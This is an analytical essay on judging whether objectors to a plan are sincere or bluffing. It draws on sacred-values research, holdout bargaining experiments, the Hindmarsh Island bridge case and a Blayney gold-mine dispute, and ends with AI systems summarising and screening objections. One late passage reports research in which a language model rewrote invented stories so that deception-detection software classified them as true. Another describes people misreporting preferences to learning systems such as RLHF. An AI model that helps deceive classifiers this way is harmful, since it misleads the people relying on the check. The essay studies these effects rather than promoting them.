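The best evidence on such refusals comes from *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007), for which Ginges, Atran and colleagues surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Everyone opposed compromise on the issues, but some rejected any trade, however much their people would gain. Ginges and colleagues called these people moral absolutists and said they held the issue as a sacred value. Absolutists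 made up 46 per cent of the settlers, 54 per cent of the students and roughly 80 per cent of the refugees.

Each participant then read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. The first contained only a painful compromise, the second added a material benefit, and the third added a symbolic concession by the other side instead of the material benefit. Each group took part in two experiments, one of which is described here.

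| Group | Compromise | Material benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli settlers | Israel gives up 99 per cent of the West Bank | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up any claim to a right of return |
| Palestinian students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel formally gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
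| Palestinian refugees | Palestinians give up their right to return to homes in Israel | The United States and the European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

The material benefit softened people who opposed the compromise without being absolutists, as an economist would expect. But absolutists became angrier, more disgusted and more supportive of violent opposition when the deal included money or, in some versions, a life free from war.

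Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect. Among absolutist students, they roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust at the deal, and among absolutist settlers, they cut intense support for a violent response by a factor of four. Participants didn't seem to think these concessions made the deal more likely to work. The concessions appear to have mattered because the other side gave up something sacred too.

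The river objector may well react in the same way. Suppose the neighbours double their offer and the objector, who had been polite, starts shouting. A judge who thinks in terms of bargaining will see an act to push the price up, when the objector may simply feel insulted. If the neighbours then publicly acknowledged what the river means to the objector, and gave up something of similar importance to themselves, the objector might calm down, whereas someone who wanted cash would have less reason to.

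This suggests a better version of the price test, in which the judge watches whether a higher offer weakens or strengthens the objection. It would soon stop working on bluffers, however, because anyone who knew what the judge was looking for could act insulted. The survey participants had no payment to win by faking anger. The deals were also hypothetical, and a person who is less angry about a deal hasn't necessarily agreed to it.

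Parties can firmly refuse to give way on single issues and still have room for a wider deal. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* used representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians and identified 55 deals out of 256 that both groups preferred to the status quo. But a deal that a group as a whole prefers can still be intolerable to some of its members.

The wording of an offer also affects how people respond to it. According to Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off*, people find taboo trades less offensive when negotiators use vague language about "costs and benefits". They are also more willing to sell an organ when told it is the only way to save a life. So the same objector might pass or fail the price test depending on how the judge phrases the question.

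### Why two refusals can look the same

Real land deals are poor evidence of how many refusals are strategic. *The Holdout Problem and Urban Sprawl*, by Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues, points out that it is hard to observe what land is worth to its buyers and sellers. Economists have therefore built models and run laboratory games.

*A Behavioral Model of Multilateral Bargaining and Holdout* (Swope, Schmitt and colleagues, 2009) describes a proposer who wants to make as much money as possible and offers shares of a surplus to one or more responders. Some responders are strategic. Others are "sincere", meaning here that they follow a fixed rule about the smallest offer they will accept. The model's predictions were consistent with data from laboratory experiments.

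Sincere and strategic objectors can leave identical records. In a made-up case, Ann will never take less than 40, while Ben would be content with 10 but expects the offers to reach 40 if he waits. The proposer offers 20, then 30, then 40, and both refuse twice before accepting. They would behave differently only if 30 were the last offer, because Ben would take it and Ann wouldn't. Under a unanimity rule, the proposer will struggle to convince Ben that any offer is the last, because the proposer will still need his consent tomorrow.

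The river objector is like Ann with a minimum higher than anything the neighbours could pay. Until the bargaining ends, the objector's refusal looks the same as Ben's refusal while he waits for a better offer.

People have some reason to suspect that someone who holds out is bluffing. In *An Experimental Study of the Holdout Problem in a Multilateral Bargaining Game*, Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues (2009) ran six versions of a game in which a buyer needed several people's agreement. Holding out was common and, on average, profitable. Both sides opened more aggressively when there were several rounds of bargaining instead of one, and less aggressively when delay was costly. With several rounds, nearly all the exchanges eventually went through.

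That last result could mislead a judge, because the players, like those in the bargaining models described earlier, were only dividing money. The experiment is good evidence that people hold out when it pays, but it gives little idea of what share of refusals in the valley would be strategic.

Bluffers also copy people who really won't move, and the more of them do, the less a refusal reveals about whether someone is bluffing. Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, tested a theory in which some bargainers are obstinate by nature, which gives everyone else a reason to seem obstinate too. When they built such types into a laboratory game, ordinary participants imitated them.

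If a judge treats accepting money as proof that the objector was after money, and refusing it as proof that the objector wants more, no objector can show that they are sincere.

### Does past conduct fit?

A bluffer will usually have shown no interest in the value they cite until they could gain from it. A sincere objector with a common value tends to have evidence of earlier interest without having set out to collect it. A farmer who has ploughed a field for years, for example, can produce receipts.

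An objector may have no record of acting on a rare value because they have never needed to, as when nobody has tried to move the river before. An objector who did act may have hidden the reason. Someone who once signed a petition against a weir might have written that it would spoil the fishing, because that sounded more respectable than a belief about the river's course. The petition would then make their current objection look insincere.

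The judge also has to know what the objector's value requires. Suppose someone who objects to tampering with a river once helped to dig an irrigation ditch. An outsider might take the ditch as a sign that the objection is a bluff, but the objector may believe that people can take water from a river as long as they leave its course alone.

A recently adopted value can also be sincere. Scientific American describes a study in which Morteza Dehghani and colleagues asked 75 Iranians about giving up their country's nuclear programme, a fairly new cause with no long religious history. Everyone read about a deal in which the United States would cut military aid to Israel in return, and for half of them the deal also paid Iran $40 billion. Participants who held the programme sacred, saying Iran shouldn't give it up whatever the consequences, predicted less support and more anger among the Iranian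 people when the deal included the money. These predictions are a less direct measure than the participants' own reactions, but the pattern matches the one Ginges and colleagues found for much older disputes. Anyone who demands decades of evidence before accepting an objection as sincere will therefore probably dismiss some people whose convictions are recent and real.

### Can the objector explain the value?

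Judges want to hear reasons. A competent bluffer will have prepared some, perhaps with a lawyer's help, and will have chosen a value that is easy to talk about. A sincere objector with a familiar value needs very few words, such as "I grew up in that house," because the judge can fill in the rest.

The river objector has to supply the whole explanation, possibly without the vocabulary for it. Ylikoski describes Miller's view that people draw explanations of their conduct from a shared stock of plausible motives, and struggle to account for themselves when nothing in it fits. The objector may say "it just isn't right" and then repeat it. Most people are never asked why they shouldn't sell their grandmother's ashes, and they would do little better if they were.

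Suppose 70 per cent of bluffers explain their objections fluently, as do 90 per cent of sincere objectors with familiar values and 35 per cent of sincere objectors with rare ones. Fluency is then weak evidence of sincerity when the claimed value is familiar, but evidence of bluffing when it is rare, because a bluffer is twice as likely to be fluent as a sincere objector with a rare value. A judge who gives credit for fluency in both cases will favour the bluffers among those who claim a rare value.

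Some objectors are also forbidden to explain their reasons. Religious or customary rules can restrict knowledge of a sacred place to certain members of a community, as in the Hindmarsh Island bridge dispute in Australia. An objector who follows those rules will look evasive to an outsider.

### Does anyone else confirm it?

A bluffer who has invented a belief will struggle to find independent people who share it, although friends may claim to share it in return for part of the payment. A sincere objector can easily find supporters for a common value, but would generally be expected to lack them for a rare one.

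Suppose one person in 1,000, or about 8 million people worldwide, believes that a river's course must not be altered. If these people are scattered at random, the chance that none of an objector's 999 neighbours shares the belief is 0.999^999, or about 37 per cent. The objector could easily be alone in the valley while sharing the belief with millions of people elsewhere.

Some people who could vouch for the objector may not come forward. A neighbour who faintly remembers the objector talking about the river has no stake in the matter, and Ratner and Miller's fourth study suggests that people without a stake hold back from public action unless someone makes it clear that they are welcome. If fellow believers come forward, the judge may discount them as interested parties or suspect them of coordinating their story.

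Few people may share the objector's belief, but a sister or an old colleague who thinks it is nonsense may still be able to confirm that the objector has held it for years. That is better evidence of sincerity than a witness sharing the belief, provided the witness won't receive any of the money. The 999 neighbours who accepted the plan have shown only what they think about the river.

### Four failures with one cause

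The river objector could fail all four tests, and a judge might reasonably take that as proof of bluffing. If the judge thinks each failure is three times as likely from a bluffer as from a sincere objector, and starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of sincerity, four independent failures would divide those odds by 81. That would leave a 5 per cent chance that the objector is sincere.

But the failures are not independent if they all happen because the objector's value is rare. An objector whose belief is unfamiliar to the judge is likely to have no recognisable record, no ready explanation and no supporters nearby, and to refuse money for reasons the judge doesn't understand. Once the judge has counted one of these failures, the others may add almost no evidence. If the judge divides the odds by three only once, the chance that the objector is sincere is 57 per cent.

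## The Hindmarsh Island bridge dispute

In the 1990s, a group of Aboriginal women in South Australia were in much the same position as the imaginary river objector. They objected to a bridge because of a belief that most people had never heard of, that was not recorded in any book and that they were not supposed to explain, so they would have failed most tests of sincerity. An official inquiry concluded that somebody had made the belief up, but nearly six years later a judge who heard different evidence was not convinced of this.

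Hindmarsh Island lies near the mouth of the River Murray, in the traditional country of the Ngarrindjeri people. For decades drivers could reach it only by ferry, and on public holidays they sometimes queued for hours. In 1990 Tom and Wendy Chapman, whose company had built a marina on the island, won approval to enlarge the marina and build a bridge. The fullest account of what followed is the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in the Chapmans' later lawsuit, *Chapman v Luminis Pty Ltd (No 5)* (2001).

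In May 1994 a group of Ngarrindjeri women wrote to Robert Tickner, the federal minister for Aboriginal affairs, to oppose the bridge. They told him they had discussed "women's business", sacred knowledge they could not share with any man. The next month, 35 women met Cheryl Saunders, a law professor whom Tickner had asked for a report. They chose Doreen Kartinyeri to tell her more. Deane Fergie, an anthropologist working for the bridge's Aboriginal opponents, put part of Kartinyeri's account into envelopes marked for women only. In outline, the women believed that the island and the waters around it were vital to the survival of the Ngarrindjeri, and that joining the island to the mainland would be catastrophic.

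On 9 July 1994 Tickner banned the bridge for 25 years. The federal heritage law allowed him to protect places of particular significance in Aboriginal tradition but did not oblige him to. The women therefore had no formal veto, but their objection had the same effect once he accepted it.

### The royal commission

The following year, other Ngarrindjeri women said the belief was a hoax, and the South Australian government set up a royal commission under Iris Stevens. The Hindmarsh Island Bridge Royal Commission's *Transcript of Proceedings* (1995) records her instructions to find out whether any aspect of the "women's business" was a fabrication and, if so, how it came about, how far it went and what it was for. In December 1995 she found that all of it was fabricated to obtain Tickner's ban.

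By then a court had overturned the ban because of how Tickner had imposed it. In 1997 the federal parliament passed the Hindmarsh Island Bridge Act, which stopped ministers from using the heritage law against the bridge. Construction resumed in late 1999 and finished while the Chapmans' lawsuit was still in court.

Stevens was testing whether the objection was sincere. A strategic objector would accept the bridge if there were nothing to gain by opposing it. Even if Stevens was right that the reason was invented, she had not shown that the people who gave it would otherwise have accepted the bridge. Someone could sincerely want to stop a bridge and still invent a better reason for opposing it, and the women's first letter also complained about disturbed graves.

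People can sincerely hold a belief that someone else invented. Marion Maddox's *What is a 'fabrication'?* points out that the commission appeared to accept that some people did so in this case. If one person made the belief up in April 1994 and thirty others believed it by June, those thirty were objecting sincerely. Maddox also counted more than thirteen people or groups whom Stevens's report treated, at different points, as the source of the story.

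The Chapmans later sued Tickner, Saunders, Fergie and others for their losses. Justice John von Doussa, who heard the case, set out the main grounds for Stevens's finding and explained why he had not reached the same conclusion.

### A secret that came out late

The state approved the bridge in 1990, but nobody mentioned women's business until 1994, when construction was close. The objection might well have come that late whether someone was inventing it or had been keeping a secret for as long as possible. Kartinyeri understood that wrongly revealing such knowledge could bring sickness or even death. The women told Saunders they were afraid of revealing the secret and still losing the case.

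Von Doussa thought the timing was not a useful sign by itself, because a secret tradition could be expected to emerge late whether it was genuine or fabricated. He added that the few women said to hold the knowledge lived far apart. The anthropologist whom the Chapmans hired in 1990 had discussed the island with four Ngarrindjeri men in person and with no women.

Stevens had other evidence besides the timing. She relied on a recording in which an anthropologist described telling a Ngarrindjeri couple, in March 1994, that it would be nice if there were some women's business. On 12 April a federal official said the application for protection needed cultural significance as well as archaeology. In June 1995 Doug Milera, the secretary of the Aboriginal heritage committee that opposed the bridge, told a television journalist that the whole thing was a fabrication. He later took this back, saying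 he had been drunk.

Von Doussa answers the first two points fairly well in his judgment. In January 1994, before either remark, Milera and another man told a lawyer that their fundamental objection was that the bridge would link the island to the mainland. So nobody invented that part in April. Somebody could still have added the women's part afterwards, but von Doussa thought it unlikely that people could so quickly have made up a story that fitted so well with what the men had already said.

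Von Doussa said much less about the confession. Milera did not testify in the lawsuit, and without admissible evidence of what he had said, von Doussa declined to guess how much weight it deserved. The confession remains the strongest part of the commission's case, because a confession is more likely if there was a hoax than if there wasn't. But it was confusing, because according to Maddox, Milera said nine times in the same interview that he believed in the women's business. The commission took him to mean only that such a belief now existed.

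### What the books left out

The standard work on the Ngarrindjeri is *A World That Was*, which Ronald and Catherine Berndt based on interviews from around 1940. They wrote that the society seemed to have had no secret rituals that separated the sexes. The commission thought researchers were unlikely to have missed a body of secret women's knowledge, and even less likely to have missed one about this particular place.

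The lack of any mention of women's secrets in the literature is some evidence that they were invented, since a careful researcher would be expected to notice that women had secrets even without learning what they were. How strong this evidence is depends on how thorough the researchers were. The Berndts said that they had relied on the memories of a very small number of people. Fergie, who got access to their field notes by court order, found nothing in them to support the introductory passage on which the Chapmans relied.

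The notes of another researcher, Alison Brookman, were ambiguous. In 1939 she had interviewed Pinkie Mack, one of the Berndts' main informants, and headed one page "Birth – Secret". Mack translated all but three of the Ngarrindjeri words Brookman wrote down. Two of the three were on that page, and one of those two means taboo, secret or sacred. Brookman testified that by "secret" she had meant only "private". But she did not remember the conversation. Before she testified, a museum anthropologist had also sent her the notes with a letter saying that he and his colleagues thought no secret women's business existed. Von Doussa accepted that the page might point to secret knowledge among women.

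The experts disagreed, and von Doussa preferred the ones who thought the tradition plausible. He doubted the objectivity of Philip Clarke, the anthropologist who had argued most firmly against it. Clarke could still have been right, but his diaries showed that he had decided Fergie was wrong within hours of hearing about the ban and before reading her report.

### The women who had not heard of it

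Twelve Ngarrindjeri women told the commission that they knew nothing of the belief. Stevens found them credible and concluded that only Kartinyeri had known of it. She thought it highly unlikely that a belief so important to the whole people could have been kept so secret.

Eight of the twelve testified again in the Chapmans' lawsuit, and von Doussa also found them sincere. He accepted that they had never heard of the restricted knowledge but didn't think this meant that nobody else had. Kartinyeri said that women passed the knowledge on only to relatives they judged suitable. Several of the eight regarded Ngarrindjeri traditions as historical curiosities, so an older relative might well have chosen not to tell them. One witness for the Chapmans said that an aunt had told her about a secret initiation place, which she had to keep to herself.

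Fergie reported that only four of the 35 women at the meeting with Saunders had known the secret since puberty. If the same share of all Ngarrindjeri women knew it, and the commission had picked twelve women at random, the chance that none of them knew would be (31/35)^12, or about 23 per cent. But the twelve were not a random sample, because women who had never heard of the belief were the most likely to come forward and dispute it. Their testimony is therefore weak evidence of how many others knew.

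A woman who did know about women's business on the island might also deny it. Veronica Brodie testified that she told Dorothy Wilson at one meeting that she knew nothing about it. She said she did this because she thought it would be wrong to discuss it with Wilson, and that she separately told Fergie "it did happen". Von Doussa believed Brodie. Her account is a reason not to accept every denial, but anyone who explained away all denials this way could never discover that a secret was invented.

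The claim that only one woman knew came largely from Wilson, who said Kartinyeri had announced it at two meetings in June 1994. Saunders and several women who were present contradicted her. Von Doussa thought Wilson was honest but had unconsciously rebuilt her memories to fit what she had come to believe.

### Judging a belief without knowing what it was

The women who supported the claim refused to take part in the commission, saying they had a duty to protect the knowledge. Stevens never saw the envelopes, but worked out what was probably in them from the published parts of the reports and Fergie's evidence. According to Maddox, one lawyer repeatedly invited witnesses to assume that the envelopes contained a particular claim and then asked them about it.

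Someone guarding a real secret would be expected to refuse to explain it, but someone with nothing to reveal might refuse too. The women's partial disclosures were just as hard to interpret. Saunders's assistant wrote down a remark by one of the women: "the knowledge seen as trade for what they want". A suspicious judge would take this as bargaining. The assistant took it to mean that the women were reluctantly breaking their own rules to protect the area, which fits the rest of her notes.

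To learn more without making the secret public, von Doussa closed the court to all men except himself, allowed each party two female lawyers, and heard from four women who had read the envelopes. They had forgotten much of the contents, but their recollections differed from the commission's guess in important ways. Stevens had inferred that the islands were sacred because of certain practices that once took place there. The witnesses described a belief about the islands and waters themselves, which the practices merely reflected.

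Stevens had also objected that the beliefs were "not supported by any form of logic", since nobody could explain why a bridge would make the Ngarrindjeri infertile. Even in the closed court, the explanation went little further than Kartinyeri's remark that "if you link any part of the body to another you will die". Von Doussa thought this was the wrong test, because spiritual beliefs depend on a leap of faith. Most sincere religious beliefs would also fail that test. If anything, someone inventing a belief to persuade a government minister would have reason to choose one that was easier to follow.

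In the lawsuit, the Chapmans argued that existing structures made the claim suspect. Governments had long ago built barrages near the island, low dams that keep seawater out of the river. There was no record that the Ngarrindjeri had objected to them, so the Chapmans questioned why a bridge would be so terrible. Fergie's informants told her that they had been powerless to stop the barrages, and von Doussa found this convincing. People may object to a new harm even if they couldn't prevent an earlier one. A witness also remembered a Ngarrindjeri man complaining at a meeting in May 1994 that the barrages had changed the coastline. As with the irrigation ditch in the river example, an outsider who doesn't know exactly what a belief forbids can easily see a contradiction that isn't there.

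### What the 2001 judgment decided

Von Doussa was not satisfied that the knowledge "was fabricated or that it was not part of genuine Aboriginal tradition". The Chapmans had to prove on the balance of probabilities that the tradition wasn't genuine, and they failed, but he did not find that it was genuine. If he had thought the chances exactly even, the Chapmans would still have failed, and the women would also have failed if the burden of proof had been theirs. He wrote that anyone who wanted a definitive answer from the court was expecting the impossible.

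He did not rely only on the burden of proof. He believed Brodie's evidence that her sister had passed restricted knowledge on to her, found some support in the historical records, and rejected Wilson's account of the crucial meetings.

The judgment did not formally overturn the commission's finding, because the lawsuit was not an appeal. Von Doussa said that he and Stevens had applied the same standard of proof to different evidence. He heard from Kartinyeri and nine other women who supported the claim, none of whom had testified to the commission. The Chapmans' case did not depend on this question alone. According to the Federal Court of Australia's summary, the negligence claims failed because none of the people they sued owed their company a duty of care, and von Doussa found that the ban had caused the company no loss.

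### The case that it was invented

People who still believe the claim was invented can point to considerable evidence that von Doussa did not think decisive. Kartinyeri had previously said that she knew little about Ngarrindjeri culture. In April 1994 she asked museum staff for information about the island. The next month, a solicitor told the women that their letter to Tickner was not enough, and they added a passage copied from an archaeologist's report. Three days later Kartinyeri wrote to Tickner that she had always known the stories but "until recently" had not known exactly which place they concerned. She later explained that she had meant the site of the bridge.

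People assembling a claim to satisfy a legal requirement could have produced all this. So could people who had an incomplete tradition and were revealing as little of it as they could. Someone might also do some of both, taking real fragments of old knowledge and tying them more firmly to the bridge than anyone had before. Von Doussa accepted that a tradition could adapt to new circumstances and still be a tradition, since nobody had needed a rule about bridges before European settlement.

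Wilson had her own reasons for doubting the women's business. She said she had asked several Ngarrindjeri women about the belief, including the elderly Laura Kartinyeri, and none knew of it. She also found it suspicious that a man had been the first to mention the resemblance between the landscape and a woman's body, which was supposed to be a women's secret. Von Doussa replied that the resemblance belonged to an outer layer of the knowledge, which men could know. He also found it odd that Wilson had voted in June 1994 to let Doreen Kartinyeri tell Saunders about the women's business, when she said she had already stopped believing in it. Wilson explained that she had kept quiet because of her job at an Aboriginal club.

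The newspaper column *Secrets & Lies* (2001) complained that the judgment seemed to make it impossible to tell genuine traditions from cynical inventions. This worry is serious because if a genuine secret can be disclosed late, unrecorded, unknown to most people and hard to understand, it is hard to see what could count against a claim that one exists.

Some evidence could help show whether the belief was sincere or invented. In her letter to Tickner, Doreen Kartinyeri named Laura Kartinyeri, who was still alive, as one of the people who had told her the stories. Von Doussa thought it would be amazing for someone inventing a belief to name a living person outside the plot who could expose it. But Laura Kartinyeri's own evidence is unclear, because people dispute whether she denied the knowledge shortly before she died in 1995. A local man, Rocky Marshall, also published a letter in June 1994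 recounting a similar story about the landscape. He said he had heard it from his grandmother, a nurse who had worked with Aboriginal people. He may have picked it up from local gossip, though von Doussa thought that unlikely.

The commission had reasonable grounds for suspicion, especially after Milera's confession, but not for certainty that the whole belief was invented. Several of its main reasons would have applied almost equally to a genuine secret, and it had not heard from the women who said they held one.

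### The gold mine near Blayney

The same section of the heritage law is now at issue in a dispute over the McPhillamys gold project near Blayney, New South Wales. In August 2024 the environment minister, Tanya Plibersek, used it to protect the headwaters of the Belubula River, where the mining company Regis Resources planned to build a dam for its waste. Oataway and Cole (2024) reported in *Plibersek releases reasons why $1bn McPhillamy's gold mine near Blayney is on hold* that she decided the permanent loss to Aboriginal heritage outweighed the financial cost.

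Her decision relied partly on a Dreaming story (a traditional account of ancestral beings) about the blue-banded bee. The story was submitted late in the process by a member of a Wiradyuri corporation that represents some of the area's traditional owners, and its contents never became public. When a judge ordered that they stay secret, one headline read *Secret bee business*, echoing the phrase "secret women's business" from the Hindmarsh Island dispute.

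Regis's arguments also resembled those made in the Hindmarsh Island dispute. *Miner puts minister's $1bn reasoning on trial* (Dowling, 2025) reported the company's complaint that accepting the story without independent scrutiny "lacked any rational basis". The Canadian Mining Journal's *Regis Resources takes $130m writedown as gov't call makes project unviable* reported that Regis also stressed that another Aboriginal body, the Orange Local Aboriginal Land Council, had not opposed the mine. Like the Ngarrindjeri women who disputed the belief about Hindmarsh Island, the council can say what its own members know, but not whether other people's beliefs are sincere.

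In October 2026 Justice James Stellios struck down the protection order, as UA.News reported in *Australian court overturns decision to protect gold mine site*. He ruled that the bee story amounted to a new application, so Plibersek should have sent it to an official reporter and allowed public consultation. He did not rule on whether the area was culturally significant. The matter returned to the current minister, Murray Watt, who must decide how to consult the public about a story whose contents are secret.

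Regis may still build the mine. In 2024 it said that finding another way to store the waste could take five to ten years and might never succeed. But *Regis revives billion-dollar gold project* (Brown, 2026) reported that the company published an alternative plan in June 2026 and hopes to make a final investment decision in the first half of 2028. A higher gold price may have helped, but companies also have a reason to exaggerate what an objection will cost them.

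## When an AI model judges the objection

The royal commission and the lawsuit over Hindmarsh Island each examined one objection at great length. An AI system that plans works in many valleys might receive thousands of objections a week, and software would probably read most of them. It might summarize them for the planners, then estimate which objectors are bluffing. Researchers have tested language models on similar jobs, using material such as opinions about tariffs and arguments about camels. None of these tests asked a model to judge why someone was objecting to a plan, so their results apply to the valley only by analogy.

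### What a summary leaves out

In the position paper *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) propose using language models to sort and summarise thousands of contributions to a public debate, a job that would otherwise need teams of trained facilitators. They want people to keep making the judgements, so a model that dismissed objections would go well beyond their proposal. But a summary that leaves out an objection can have the same effect, because planners can't respond to something they never read. Enríquez and colleagues warn that language models' summaries often underrepresent minority views.

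*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measures how well AI summaries cover individual people's opinions. For each of ten questions, on subjects such as tipping, refugees and vaccination, the researchers collected answers from 300 people in the United States and had 18 language models summarise them. General-purpose language models agreed poorly with people about how well a summary covered an opinion, so the researchers trained a small model on thousands of ratings by people who had read a summary and said how well it reflected their own view. The small model gives each pairing of an opinion and a summary a score between 0 and 1.

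To study minority opinions, the researchers collected 1,000 new answers to each of two questions, one about the Trump administration's tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives. They identified minorities both by asking people whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans and by using software to find answers with unusual content. The two methods picked out almost entirely different people. One person gave the unusual answer that AI helped them ferment kombucha, but didn't think of themselves as a minority. Another person, who just wasn't sure what the tariffs would do, did think of themselves as a minority.

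The summaries covered both kinds of minority opinion less well. People who considered themselves a minority scored up to 0.08 lower than everyone else on tariffs and about 0.02 lower on AI. The answers that the software picked out scored an average of 0.03 and 0.04 lower. When the researchers repeated the software test on all ten original questions, the gap averaged about 0.036 and appeared with every model. Randomly chosen groups of the same sizes differed by about 0.001, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

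These gaps are small, and an average can't show whether the summaries described many unusual opinions slightly less well or left a few out. The scoring model is also imperfect. Its scores correlated at about 0.48 with people's own ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and it may sometimes miss an unusual opinion that a summary contains. Newer language models may write better summaries than those of 2025.

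But even a summary that represents everyone in proportion would be a poor basis for a unanimity rule. If one person in 1,000 objects to moving the river, that person's proportional share of a 500-word summary is half a word. A report on public opinion could reasonably leave the objection out, but under a unanimity rule it matters most, because it alone can block the move.

A summary can also keep an objection but change it. People who considered themselves a minority tended to write with less confidence or clarity, which the researchers think made their opinions easier to overlook. Suppose the river objector writes "it just isn't right" several times, and the summary reports that one resident has environmental concerns. The planners offer to plant trees along the new course, the objector refuses, and the refusal looks like an attempt to get a better offer.

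### Can a model tell whether someone means it?

If the objection reaches the next stage intact, a model has to decide whether the objector means it. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) tested a similar judgment in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*. They called a text deceptive if its author argued for something they didn't believe, whether or not it was true. By this definition, someone who believes the earth is flat is honest when they argue that it is flat and deceptive when they argue that it is round.

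For the English part of the study, 422 people in the United Kingdom each saw ten statements, such as "camels store fat in their humps" or "camels store water in their humps". They chose the one they believed most strongly and explained why. They then wrote one argument for that statement and one for its opposite, and were promised a bonus if they were convincing. The researchers also gathered two similar collections in German, for a total of about 2,800 usable texts.

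The researchers first looked for features that earlier research had linked to lying, such as less detail or fewer uses of the word "I". None correlated with deception to a statistically significant degree in any of the three collections. They then asked four language models to judge the texts. With a simple prompt, the models were right about 43 to 55 per cent of the time on texts set aside for the final test, roughly the same as tossing a coin. Two larger models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, received more detailed instructions and, in some runs, worked examples. They were right 46 to 58 per cent of the time.

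The models mostly called texts honest, and the few they flagged as deceptive were often honest too. The final English test had 75 honest texts and 75 deceptive ones. GPT-4o-mini flagged 19 texts, 12 of which were honest. Mistral-7B, a small model, did a little better, flagging 11 deceptive texts and 9 honest ones. If a screen with Mistral's error rates judged 800 sincere objectors and 200 strategic ones, it would dismiss 96 sincere people and about 29 bluffers, and let the other 171 bluffers through. A judge who thought an objector 80 per cent likely to be sincere should lower that only to about 77 per cent after a flag.

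The instructions also made a large difference. In the English test, Mistral flagged 12 per cent of the honest texts when given the simple prompt, and at least 90 per cent when given longer instructions and told to reason step by step before answering. The two larger models didn't change in this way. Still, a designer could make a screen much harsher by changing a few lines of a prompt, without any objector knowing.

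Software does better at detecting lies in some other settings. In the same study, a model trained on opinion essays about subjects such as euthanasia correctly classified about 78 per cent of essays it hadn't seen. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent meta-analysis in which trained classifiers averaged 74.4 per cent accuracy. Velutharambath and colleagues suspect that much of this success comes from quirks in how researchers collected particular sets of texts. Even if they are wrong, these classifiers need many examples reliably labelled as honest or deceptive. A designer would probably struggle to find such examples for the river objection, since past dismissals show only what earlier judges thought.

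The language models in the study are weak by current standards, and a newer one may notice more. Even a newer model can't find signs of lying that aren't in the text, though people may leave more signs at a hearing than in an essay about camels. A model that could search old records might do better still, because it could find the letter the objector wrote ten years ago about the sanctity of the river.

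Even a perfect lie detector would miss some strategic objections, because people can say true things for strategic reasons. The neighbour who only wants a larger payment is telling the truth when warning that the new course would flood the school.

### Beliefs that look like factual errors

Velutharambath and colleagues also had the models give a short reason for each verdict, and analysed the reasons Mistral-7B gave when it was wrong. They had told it in the prompt that an author's intention mattered more than accuracy and that an honest author could hold false beliefs, but it still seemed to rely heavily on whether a text was factually correct. When it labelled honest English texts deceptive, 44 of its 72 reasons were about misrepresenting facts or science.

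The model was much more likely to judge a text truthful when people wrote about their convictions. It wrongly accepted 593 deceptive essays from the collection on subjects such as euthanasia, and in more than a third of those cases its stated reason was that the author was expressing personal beliefs or values. These errors come from one small model, and the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its verdict. But the errors suggest that the wording of an objection could strongly affect whether a model judges it sincere.

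If the river objector writes "I believe a river should keep its course," a model like this would probably accept it as a personal conviction. Suppose the objector instead writes that the river keeps the valley's children well and that they will fall ill if it moves. This health claim contradicts what the model has learned about rivers and illness, so the model may call it deceptive even if the objector has believed it since childhood. Iris Stevens made a similar mistake when she complained that no logic supported the beliefs about Hindmarsh Island.

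Farmers with flooded fields rarely face this problem, because their beliefs about water match the model's information. A bluffer can avoid it by claiming a conviction and leaving out anything that sounds like a factual claim. Sincere people with rare values may not know to do the same, or may feel that their conviction makes no sense without the part about the children.

### A well-written bluff

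Pfründer and colleagues found that a language model could rewrite invented personal stories so that software trained to detect deception usually classified them as true. They tested this on only one classifier, and an objection isn't a personal story, but a strategic objector might well use a language model in the same way. An AI model judging objections could then accept one from a skilled strategic objector and reject one from a sincere person who writes awkwardly.

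Sincere objectors can use a chatbot too, and some would explain themselves much better with its help. The style of an objection would be very little evidence of sincerity if everyone used one. If only some people did, the screen would partly sort objectors by whether they had help. Those without help might include elderly residents and anyone whose customs forbid discussing the belief with outsiders.

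People writing in a second language may be at a particular disadvantage. Velutharambath and colleagues describe research suggesting that the extra mental effort makes their honest accounts simpler and less detailed, features people associate with lying. A chatbot could fix the language, but it might also replace an odd belief with a more familiar one, such as concern for fish. If the planners then showed that the fish would be safe, the objector would look insincere for continuing to object.

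### Why designers worry about strategic answers

A designer would also be wrong to ignore strategy altogether. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews systems that learn from data how to combine many people's preferences, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots. In RLHF, people called annotators compare or rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they preferred. An and Du treat this as a form of voting, in which annotators who care about the result can have a reason to exaggerate.

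Suppose three annotators rate an answer from 0 to 100, and a chatbot will give that answer only if the average is above 50. Their honest ratings are 40, 70 and 70, which average 60. The annotator who mildly dislikes the answer can block it by claiming to hate it, since a rating of 0 brings the average down to about 47.

Changing the formula can't fully remove the problem. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that every voting rule that doesn't use chance will sometimes reward a voter for misreporting their preferences, when three or more outcomes are possible and no single voter decides the result. An and Du point out that this still holds when a neural network learns the rule. Designers can measure how often manipulation succeeds and train the network to resist it. They can also give less weight to extreme answers, but that would also count against rare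 values.

Systems that keep learning give people another reason to misreport. An and Du describe research on repeated auctions, where the seller sets future terms from past bids and bidders can gain by bidding misleadingly. They list protection against this as an open problem. Similarly, someone who expects to deal with the valley's AI system for years might refuse fair offers in small disputes so that the system learns to offer more in large ones.

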